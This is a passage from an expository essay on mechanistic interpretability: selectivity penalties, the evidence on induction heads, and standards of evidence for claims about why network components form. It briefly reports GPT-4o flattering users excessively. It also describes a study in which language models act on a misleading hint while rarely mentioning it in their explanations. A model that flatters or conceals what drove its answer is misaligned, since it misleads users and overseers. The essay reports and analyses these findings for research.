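selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and *r* is its average on all the others. A neuron with an average of 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.6. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

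Ablation studies had given conflicting results about whether selective neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, altered training instead. They added the neurons' average selectivity to the loss, which let them encourage or discourage it, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

Saphra's remark in Quanta that networks do better without selective neurons fits only one of the three networks the researchers tested. In ResNet18, which classified small photographs from 200 categories, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. The benefit disappeared at 0.12, and reducing selectivity below about 0.10 hurt accuracy. In ResNet20, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without changing accuracy. In VGG16, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Making neurons more selective than they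 would naturally become harmed all three networks, so the paper's title describes that result better than it describes the effect of ordinary selectivity.

Selectivity might also survive such a penalty by being spread across several neurons. Instead of one neuron for cats, a network could have one that responds to cats and dogs and another that responds to cats and horses. Each would be less selective, but their sum would still be highest for cats. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Outside those two layers, then, selectivity had not simply moved from single neurons into combinations.

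### Selectivity early and late in training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop selective neurons they can apparently do without. They followed ResNet-50, a larger network, as it learned to classify photographs from ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). It fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last group of layers.

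They then used a penalty to suppress selectivity in the early and middle layers. Networks trained with the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate. When the penalty began at epoch 5, accuracy was about the same as without it. Selectivity in these layers therefore seems to matter mainly at the start of training, as one would expect of a stepping stone.

Ablations at different checkpoints partly supported this. Removing selective neurons did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, clearly in two of the three groups of early and middle layers and less clearly in the third. But at every stage, removing random neurons from these layers did more damage than removing the selective ones, so even early on the network did not depend more on its selective neurons than on others.

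Ranadive and colleagues call the remaining selective neurons vestigial. The word fits the early and middle layers, where the neurons helped at first and later became dispensable, but not the last layers, where they stayed important throughout, as one would expect so close to the output. In the terms used for the bracket head, an origin claim about selectivity in the earlier layers could be true while the maintenance claim is false.

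The researchers suspect that these neurons provide crude shortcuts. Early in training, the first and last layers represent pictures in similar ways, so later layers could pass on what earlier ones had already detected. The researchers say they don't know how this contributes to successful training.

Leavitt and Morcos also suppressed selectivity from the start of training, but one of their networks improved. The two studies used different networks and images, which may explain why their results differ. Neither study is enough to conclude that selectivity is generally harmful or generally necessary.

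### What else a penalty changes

A penalty can affect more than its target. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, as the success of Clark and colleagues' simple position rules shows, so when Chen and colleagues penalised attention between linked words, they also discouraged attention to nearby words. Their suppressed models did pay less attention to nearby words, and grammar may have suffered for that reason. The researchers accept that they may have changed something closely associated with syntactic attention instead of syntactic attention itself. One could test this by penalising attention between unrelated words that are equally far apart. If grammar suffered just as much, the loss of attention between grammatically linked words would not explain the harm.

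The early penalty on selectivity has a similar weakness. The weights change fastest at the start of training, so many disturbances might do more harm at epoch 0 than at epoch 5. A penalty of similar strength on an unrelated property would show how much of the harm is specific to selectivity.

A penalty may also suppress only part of what it targets. Chen and colleagues penalised only the highest attention that any head gave to a linked word. If nine heads each give 0.1 where one head used to give 0.9, the penalty falls by almost 90%, although together they may carry much of the same information. The syntax score could fall too, because no single head would pick out the right word. If grammar had survived suppression, this could have been the reason.

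Completely suppressing a component during training can leave performance unchanged if the network learns another way to do the task, much as organisms compensate for a missing gene. That would show that the component is replaceable, but it could still perform the function in a network trained normally. Researchers therefore need to examine the altered network's internals as well as its performance.

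Harm from suppressing the head does not establish the origin claim either. Training can produce a head as a by-product and later build something else on it, just as the spandrels of St Mark's were later used for mosaics. Suppressing the head would then do harm, even though it did not form for that later use. To support the origin claim, researchers also need to show that the head was already lowering the loss on brackets while it formed.

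### Larger models

BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is very small by current standards, and each condition in such an experiment requires its own training runs. Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit studies still examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. But training interventions have become a recognised method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats interventions on how mechanisms form as a way to understand models, and interventions on training as a way to make them safer.

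Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers could find a training procedure that produces a desired property without knowing why it works. For example, a developer could delay syntactic attention because this lowers the loss, without knowing what the attention heads are for.

For a large model with public checkpoints, researchers can use less compute by restarting from a checkpoint instead of from random weights. To study the bracket head, they could restart shortly before it forms and continue training in three ways: unchanged, with a penalty on attention to open brackets, and with an equally strong penalty on attention to other symbols at the same distances. If only the penalty on brackets delays the fall in the loss on closing brackets, the head probably helped the model learn to match them. Starting the same three runs from the final checkpoint would test whether the model still needs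 the head. A restart can't show what the model needed before the checkpoint, because the restarted network keeps what it had learned by then.

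## Induction heads under every kind of evidence

The bracket head is an invented example, but researchers have applied nearly all of these tests to a real component, the induction head. This is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a large language model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Biderman and colleagues describe the induction head as arguably the best-studied mechanism in language models and as a success story for research on training.

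One can easily go from that proposal to a claim about the history of induction heads, namely that they exist because they let a model learn in context.

### How an induction head works

Suppose that a text contains token A followed by token B, and that A appears again later. A model with an induction head then raises the probability that B comes next. It can do this even for a surname that was not in its training text, once the surname has appeared in the present one. The simplest version needs two heads in different layers:

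1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to A and copies information about it. The network's activity at B now records that A came just before.
2. When A appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, compares it with these records. The record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B to the output, which makes B more probable as the next token.

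A standard single-layer model can't do this. Its heads compute the relevance of an earlier token from only that token and the current one, and B by itself doesn't show that A came before it.

The match is never perfect. A head turns its relevance scores into shares of attention by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If one of 100 earlier tokens matches, and its score is 5 points higher than all the others, its share is

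*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 99) ≈ 0.60

A lead of 10 points gives a share of 0.996, but no finite lead gives exactly 1.

Some models may get the same result another way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head attends to the previous A and copies its position, and that the induction head then attends one place further along. They define induction heads by behaviour, because the weights of large models are hard to analyse. They test heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where familiar word pairs are no help. A head passes if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more probable.

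### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the average loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. At that level, a model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

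Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. In a token-by-token comparison on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which had appeared before. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would produce that error, which a general improvement in prediction would not explain.

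Timing alone does not rule out a common cause. Models may learn during this period to combine layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning. The researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, so events that seem simultaneous may not be. They also trained each model once and, apart from a check on a second dataset, gave related models the same text in the same order, so the 34 models are not independent observations.

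To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that a head compares with the current token to work out where to attend. In the altered models, the key at position *j* was a mixture of the token's own key and the previous token's:

new *k*ⱼ = *w* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *w*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

During training, the model learned a separate value of *w*, between 0 and 1, for each head. The key at B could now contain information about A without a previous-token head. If induction heads drive in-context learning, this change should let one-layer models acquire it and two-layer models acquire it sooner, and it did both.

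The one-layer result weakens the common-cause explanation, because a model with only one attention layer cannot combine layers. But the change could help any head that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, not just induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models could have mechanisms that small ones lack.

### What the ablations measured

Olsson and colleagues ablated each attention head in turn at many checkpoints of their small models, which had up to six layers. In models made only of attention heads, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning from the start of the sudden rise to the end of training. Models that also had layers of neurons were harder to interpret. In one six-layer model, removing an induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score. They ran no ablations on the large models, where a full set would have taken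 a lot of compute.

The ablation replaced each head's output with zeros but kept every attention pattern from the intact run, so it could not change where later heads attended. This isolates what a head contributes through its output. It would also hide most of the importance of a previous-token head, which contributes mainly by determining where the induction head attends.

The in-context learning score can also rise when a model gets worse. Removing most of the other heads increased the score. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.3 and the loss at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.7. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model has become worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the score rose because copying from the context can help with more tokens when ordinary prediction fails.

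They graded their own evidence for two claims:

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with layers of neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating seems generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The researchers rated the architecture change as only weak evidence for it, which leaves the timing, the resemblance to small models and some examples. In one example, a head in the largest model was given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line began with a month or a colour and whether an animal or a fruit followed. The head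 put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. It also passed the test with random tokens, so a copying head can do something more abstract. But a few chosen heads don't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested how well the simple description fits by replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised rules. He calculated how much of the loss caused by ablation each rule recovered. "Always attend to the previous token" recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on pairs of tokens added another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the head's contribution came from something these rules leave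 out.

### What the heads need in order to form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks, again made only of attention heads, on a task they could control completely. Each sequence showed pictures of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again. In "A 0 B 1 A", the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

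At first the loss levelled off at 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one was correct. Later the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%. During the drop, heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label.

Ablation would have been a misleading test of these heads. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads barely changed accuracy, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered it by about one percentage point. Yet the strongest head alone was enough for 98% accuracy, and the other seven together could make up for its absence.

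Singh and colleagues then retrained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. The network therefore needs an induction head but no particular one, and the extra heads speed up learning. Explaining why the network has induction heads doesn't explain why this head became one.

The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest in the full network, as one would expect if heads compete to reduce the same error. But competition doesn't explain the whole order in which heads emerged, because the second to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. The researchers suggest that the strongest head may have helped it.

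Their other experiments used clamping, which holds some of the network's activity at chosen values throughout training. In effect, they gave the network finished parts and watched it learn the rest. A simple loss with three numbers shows why this helps:

*L* = ½(1 − *abc*)²

The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is −*bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope is about 0.01 in size, because increasing *a* barely reduces the loss while *b* and *c* are small. If *b* and *c* are already 1, the size is 0.9, 90 times as large. Three parts that depend on one another can thus produce a long plateau in the loss and then a sudden drop, even though each would improve smoothly if the others were in place.

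Clamping suggested three such parts in the real network. The first marks each token with the token before it, the second finds the match, and the third copies the label to the output. Supplying only perfect attention to the previous token changed little. When the researchers supplied the whole marking step, the drop in loss took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying, the loss fell smoothly.

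More kinds of characters in the data slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Researchers had usually treated copying as the easy part, so someone who looked only at the attention patterns would probably have missed one reason the loss dropped late.

The origin claim is about as well supported on this task as it could be for any component. The loss could not fall much below 0.69 unless the network used the context, and the second-layer heads formed as it did so. But the researchers designed the task so that using the context was the only way to succeed, whereas a language model has many other ways to lower its loss.

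### In-context learning that fades

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer networks on a task that could be solved in two ways. They used the same collection of characters, but each character always had the same label in training. The network saw eight labelled characters and then one to label. Three of the eight were of the same kind as the last, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorise the labels of all 1,600 kinds.

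Two tests distinguished these strategies. In one, the researchers assigned new labels, 0 or 1, at random in each sequence, so only copying from the context could score above 50%. In the other, the context contained no matching character, so only memory could help. The networks first became good at the copying test. With further training they lost this ability, while their scores on the memory test slowly rose and the training loss continued to fall. Earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline began, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

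Singh and colleagues suspect that training favours memory because attention is never perfectly sharp. If a head gives 99.6% of its attention to the right label and the network assigns that label the same probability, a loss of about 0.004 remains, which a memorised answer can reduce further. They didn't test this explanation, but they have better evidence that the two strategies compete for space in the network. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. When the training data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped memory but not copying.

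A penalty on large weights, closely related to weight decay, appeared to prevent the decline in in-context learning for as long as the experiments ran. In the cancelling pair, weight decay gradually removed components the task did not need. But in these networks either strategy was enough, and the penalty seems to have favoured the one that needed smaller weights. Too strong a penalty made in-context learning fade again.

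The decline also occurred at several network depths and when the researchers replaced the pictures with token embeddings from language models. But they did not test whole language models, and they used only two seeds. They measured behaviour and did not track induction heads, which they mention only as a possible cause. The heads might have remained but had less influence on the output, or they might have changed function.

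Still, the result counts against the general claim that training maintains a mechanism because it lowers the loss. Using the context lowered the loss for a time, but the model stopped doing so later in training, even though this method could still solve the task. The decline was slower when there were more kinds of characters to memorise. It also came later when the data had a moderate mix of common and rare kinds, as words do. Ordinary text constantly introduces new names and phrases that no model can have memorised, which is a good reason to expect in-context learning to last longer there.

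### Later tests on language models

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations on models much larger than those Olsson and colleagues could test. The researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero while language models predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters did far worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm.

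In the networks trained on characters, the induction heads stood in for one another. They could not do so here because the researchers removed all of them at once. This result is strong evidence for the current-effect claim on artificial sequences. The largest model kept some of its ability, which suggests that it also had another way to do the task. There may be many more ways to do ordinary tasks.

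Memorisation may compete with induction heads in language models too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. According to Biderman and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights.

*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) discourages copying during training, which is the kind of intervention needed to test the origin claim. Its title suggests that some in-context learning survives. If so, the result would challenge the idea that models must learn to copy before they can learn anything else from context. It would not show whether induction heads normally form because copying lowers the loss.

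### Several abilities with one name

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the term "in-context learning", which covers different measurements:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Could memorised answers replace the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | How much lower the loss is late in a text than early in it | For some tokens |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Accuracy with new labels for familiar characters | Yes in training, no in the test |
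| Singh and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy with labels that change in every sequence | No |
| *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* | Accuracy on artificial token sequences | Probably not |

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning and chose a measure based on loss because it does not depend on a particular task. But their measure gives nearly the same value, 0.4 nats, for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position and gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Since large models are generally better at learning tasks from examples, the measure can't be a good measure of that ability.

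The steady 0.4 nats is therefore compatible with the decline that Singh and colleagues found in 2023. A language model could stay just as good at using repeated names while it stopped relying on examples for a task it had memorised. Likewise, discouraging copying could reduce the advantage at the 500th token, where repeated phrases are common, without harming a task whose answer does not appear in the prompt.

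### Which of the four claims hold

The correlation claim is secure for copying. Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend to the right earlier token in every model they examined with at least two layers, and Tom Lieberum found likely examples in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The current-effect claim also has strong support for ordinary text in small attention-only models and for artificial sequences in models with up to 3 billion parameters. These experiments don't show that induction heads account for most of large models' performance on tasks they learn from a few examples.

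The origin claim is well supported for the two-layer networks that had to read labels from the context. It is also plausible for small attention-only language models. In those models, in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of its sudden rise, and a change that made the heads easier to form made the rise happen earlier. For large models, the evidence about origins is mostly timing. In all these cases, the best-supported effect is copying what followed an earlier match, which is narrower than learning from context in general.

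The maintenance claim has the least support. It fails as a general rule if induction heads produced the behaviour that faded in the 2023 study, and none of these studies tested it directly on a language model. A researcher could continue training a checkpoint that already has induction heads, but leave out the loss on every token that completes a repeated sequence. A control run would leave out the loss on the same number of other tokens, matched for frequency and position. If the heads faded faster in the first run, the benefit of predicting repeated text had been helping to maintain them.

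## Proposed standards of evidence and the objections to them

Even for the induction head, one of the most studied components, the evidence supports some of the four claims much better than others. Most researchers who assign a purpose to a component report only one or two kinds of evidence. Others have proposed standards for such work, which differ in what they would require for the claim that the bracket head is for matching brackets.

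### A grid and a ladder

Saphra sorts evidence by whether it comes from finished networks or from networks during training. She also sorts it by whether researchers observed a pattern, found a correlation across many networks or intervened. For the bracket head, this gives six kinds of evidence:

| | Finished networks | Networks during training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The head is active when a bracket is open | The head forms just before the loss on closing brackets falls |
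| Correlation | Networks with a stronger bracket head match brackets better | Networks in which the head forms earlier learn brackets earlier |
| Intervention | Overwriting the head leads to wrong closing brackets | Suppressing the head delays the learning of brackets |

Saphra considers observation of a finished network weak evidence and thinks that observing training can provide stronger evidence. She argues that correlations are more informative when the networks differ at random, as networks with different seeds do. Similarly, geneticists prefer to study adopted children because children who grow up with their biological parents share both genes and a home with them.

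Saphra presents the grid through the story of the prinia's eggs, but the egg research looked for a cause, while the experiments on BERT looked for an effect. Ornithologists found that parasites had led to the egg markings, and the BERT experiments found that the syntactic heads improved the model's grammar. Suppressing a head during training is like stopping a bird from marking its eggs, not like moving it to an island without cuckoos, where it wouldn't need the markings. A researcher could fill in all six cells of the table without ever removing the need for the head, and still not know why it arose.

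Huang ranks claims about a component on five levels, from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The bracket head reaches the second level if a probe can detect from its activity whether a bracket is open. It reaches the third if overwriting it does more harm than overwriting other heads, on texts that were not used to choose it. The fourth requires that the harm be greater for brackets than for other tasks. The fifth requires showing what the head computes, for example by testing how its effect depends on the input.

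Huang places the copying heads of GPT-2 small on the third rung because their effect on copying was not reliably greater than their effect on sums. The ladder is useful for limiting claims in this way. But a researcher can reach the top without examining any checkpoints, so the ladder has no rung for the origin claim or the maintenance claim.

### Hypotheses that a test could refute

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on methods that build intuitions from individual examples, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the network. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses that a result could contradict.

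The hypothesis "this head is for brackets" is hard to test because almost any result is compatible with it. A better hypothesis is that replacing the head's activity with its average raises the loss on closing brackets by at least 0.1 nats more than doing the same to a random head in the same layer. If the difference is 0.02 nats, the hypothesis is wrong.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, adopt this requirement and add that claims must be reproducible and predictive. They use "reproducible" partly to mean that an interpretation should hold on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a translation model learns from text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that is active for every male doctor could be detecting either doctors or men, and testing it on a sentence about a female doctor could show which, whereas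 the training text cannot.

They rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, by judgement rather than measurement, and conclude that none meets all three requirements. They also grant that methods based on interventions come closer to what Leavitt and Morcos wanted than attention maps do.

Claims about a network's training history can also meet these requirements. For example, "Training will not produce this head if the brackets are scattered at random" is falsifiable and predicts the result of a training run that nobody has done. But claims about finished networks can meet the requirements equally well, so researchers can satisfy them without asking why a component arose.

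### Subtracting what a control can do

Eftekharizadeh (*What Would Falsify It?*, 2026) proposes a stricter test of whether an effect depends on a particular piece of information. He gave language models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. The hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. When he asked the models to explain their answers, three of the four he tested mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their explanations.

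A model might still use the hint while it writes the explanation. To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the model's activity that showed which option the hint had named. He then erased or replaced the activity along those directions and measured how the next word of the explanation changed. The result counts only to the extent that it exceeds the result of a control:

specificity = Δ(real direction) − Δ(control direction)

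Δ is how far the output moves, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. One control was a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activity. The other came from running the same fitting procedure after scrambling the labels for which option each hint named.

The pass rule was fixed before the test results were examined. A claim passes only if the real direction's effect is clearly different from zero, the control's effect is between −0.10 and 0.10, and the control reproduces less than half of the real effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If the real direction moves the output by 0.08 and the control moves it by 0.05, the claim fails because the control reproduces 63% of the effect.

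None of the three main models passed. In one of them, the real direction had a clearly larger effect than the random one, but the direction from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. With only the random control, this would have looked like a success. The scrambled-label direction came from the same differences in activity, so it probably still pointed where the model's activity varied most. A fourth model passed on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh does not treat this as proof that the model used the hint, because the real and control edits differed in size. He counts a failed test only as "not established", because the hint could act by a route he didn't examine.

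To apply this to the bracket head, a researcher could randomly label texts as having an open bracket or not, then pick the head that best fits those labels. If ablating that head harms bracket matching at least half as much as ablating the bracket head does, the claim fails. This is similar to using a null network, except that the researcher scrambles the labels rather than the weights.

### Thresholds set before the analysis

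McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a claim such as "this head is an induction head" does not let a reader tell a real discovery from a story fitted to noise. McCann, an independent researcher, set four numerical thresholds before trying to explain every weight of a small network that reads sequences of three kinds of brackets. His explanation was a simplified copy of the trained network in which he labelled the role of each part.

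| What must match | Threshold | Result for the same network |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs | Average divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| The weights | Mean squared difference below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
| The effects of altering a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| The effects of removing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

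McCann admits that three of these tests were trivial. The weights matched because the explanation was made from them. The predicted effects matched because his prediction method is mathematically equivalent to the measurement, apart from small rounding errors. The harder test used an explanation of one network to predict the effects in networks with other seeds, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. Passing a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence for a claim unless the claim could realistically have failed.

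His first method of prediction, which had failed, estimated the effect of replacing a component's activity from the slope of the loss with respect to that activity. Across five trained networks, the correlations between the estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three of the five were negative. Near the end of training the slopes are small and noisy, so they are poor predictors of the effect of a large change. Ablation measures the effect of such a change rather than the slopes that training responds to.

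### Stated assumptions and shared guidelines

Economists who claim that one thing caused another usually have to state the assumptions under which their data would show it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They propose that a paper's abstract say whether the paper makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test for each or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if one were false.

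For an ablation of the bracket head, the list of assumptions might include that the replacement removes all the head's information about brackets and that no other head takes over. Lin and Liu's examples all concern the finished network. A claim about the head's origin would also have to assume that the head had the same effect on the loss while it was forming as it has now. That assumption is false for component A in the cancelling pair, and having to write it down might have prompted someone to check it.

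Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. Six discussed some such assumptions, but none had a section on them, and none tested whether its causal claim could be false. Five treated a measure of success, such as an ablation effect, as enough to support the claim, and three more did so partly. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person rated them, so the numbers don't show how common these problems are.

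A follow-up in which two raters assessed 30 papers also found no sections on assumptions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. Between 19 and 26 of the abstracts treated a measure of success as enough, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the raters.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose instead that standards develop in public, on a website where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines for auditing a study. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, and that differences in method had made the two explanations impossible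 to compare.

Their first guidelines include running a method on null networks, testing it on randomly chosen data and reporting the failures. They call these guides rather than doctrines, because a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. Lin and Liu also worry that researchers would fill in a required section without thinking. None of the eight guidelines in Lan, Oozeer and colleagues' two main tables covers when or why a component formed.

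### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues come closest to asking for evidence about origins. They complain that most interpretability researchers neglect the ultimate cause of the structures they find, and they measure progress by three things researchers might be able to do. The easiest is to predict a property of a network before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. A harder one is to notice that a training run is going wrong and redirect it. The hardest is to choose a property in advance and design training that reliably produces it.

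Their model of a good prediction comes from Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that a moth with a tongue of that length lived there, and biologists found it more than four decades later. To make a comparable prediction about the bracket head, a researcher would have to predict whether the head will form, and roughly when, from the architecture and the training text alone. Someone who understood the head's origin should also be able to prevent it from forming by changing the text.

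Success at any of these would not prove an explanation, as Biderman and colleagues accept. A curve fitted to past runs can predict the next run without showing why it turns out that way. Biderman and colleagues also describe a goal for the whole field and do not say what a single paper must contain.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Most of the proposals test whether a component has an effect now. Only two, one by Saphra and one by Biderman and colleagues, call for evidence from training, and neither requires a test of the maintenance claim.

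| Claim about the bracket head | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | On new texts, its activity follows open brackets more closely than in null networks | A list of the texts on which it is most active |
| Current effect | Overwriting it harms bracket matching more than overwriting matched controls | A probe that finds information about brackets in its activity |
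| Origin | Strengthening it lowered the loss on closing brackets throughout its formation, and it does not form when brackets are unpredictable | A large ablation effect, or the same head in every seed |
| Maintenance | It fades in further training once brackets are unpredictable, and faster than in a control run | A large ablation effect, or weights that have stopped changing |

Researchers who think current methods already meet a fair standard have a good case for the first two claims. They can observe every number in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field.

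Controls are also becoming normal practice. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ablated growing numbers of attention heads and compared each group with random heads, averaging over many random choices. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used random heads matched by number or by layer. In GPT-Neo, random heads from the same layers scored 97.1% on the paper's measure of damage, so the researchers reported that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

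A researcher with controls like these doesn't need training checkpoints to claim that removing a head reduces copying, and it would be unfair to call that claim a just-so story. The criticism is fair if the researcher adds, without checkpoints, that the model developed the head in order to copy.

### Using a component without knowing its origin

Engineers may not need to know why a component arose. To monitor a model for insecure code, they need a feature that is reliably active when the model writes such code, and to change the model's behaviour, they need to know what altering the feature does.

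Interpretability has had practical successes. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to networks built on attention. But he conceded in August 2025 that he had no comparable success in AI safety. People noticed from GPT-4o's behaviour that it had begun to flatter users excessively, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without examining any circuit.

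Biderman and colleagues accept that safety work often needs quick fixes, but reply that a fix made without understanding may not last or carry over to new conditions. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts, but this left the bias in the model. This is evidence that patches have limits, but not that knowing why a particular component arose would have led to a better fix.

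History matters more if the model is going to change. Suppose engineers use a feature as an alarm for some behaviour, and the company then trains the model on new text. If the feature lasted only because it lowered the loss on the old text, it may fade while the behaviour remains. With evidence for the maintenance claim, the engineers could anticipate this. They could also retest the alarm after each round of training, which would usually take less work.

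### The cost of retraining

Ablation is cheap, but a training intervention needs new runs, and for the largest models even one may be out of reach.

Many experiments need only part of a training run, though. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed within about the first 5 billion tokens. If they form equally early in a model that trains on 300 billion tokens, a run that stops at 10 billion uses about 3% of the compute of a full run. Three versions with three seeds each would then use about 30%. To test maintenance, researchers can restart from a late checkpoint. If a tenth of training remains, each version uses a tenth of the compute of a full run.

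Biderman and colleagues note that published checkpoints and datasets already make studies of training possible, and small models are cheap enough to train many times. But a component that forms late needs a longer run, a small model may work differently from a large one, and outside researchers can use only the checkpoints that companies publish. The expense is a good reason not to demand training experiments of every paper. Still, a claim about a component's origin remains untested if nobody can afford the experiment, and researchers can publish a claim about its current effect without making one about its origin.

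### Usefulness as the test

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules, and no one level is the real one. The paper concludes that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best division can depend on the purpose.

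This is a sound argument about which parts to study. A researcher who wants to edit a model might treat a single head as the unit, while one who wants to compare seeds might prefer a whole step of the computation. But whether training built the head because of its effect on brackets doesn't depend on the researcher's choice.

An explanation's usefulness can also depend on whether it gets that history right. Suppose a developer thinks the head is for brackets and tries to keep it from forming by removing all brackets from the training text. If the head forms because it helps with quotation marks, it will form anyway. The same false explanation might still have worked for predicting what ablation does to the finished network.

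### Explanations that fit equally well

The tiny "exclusive or" network matched two different algorithms perfectly, so it is unclear whether any standard could pick out one explanation. Lee and colleagues see the same problem in language models, where several features can appear to influence one behaviour and researchers have no principled way to choose between them.

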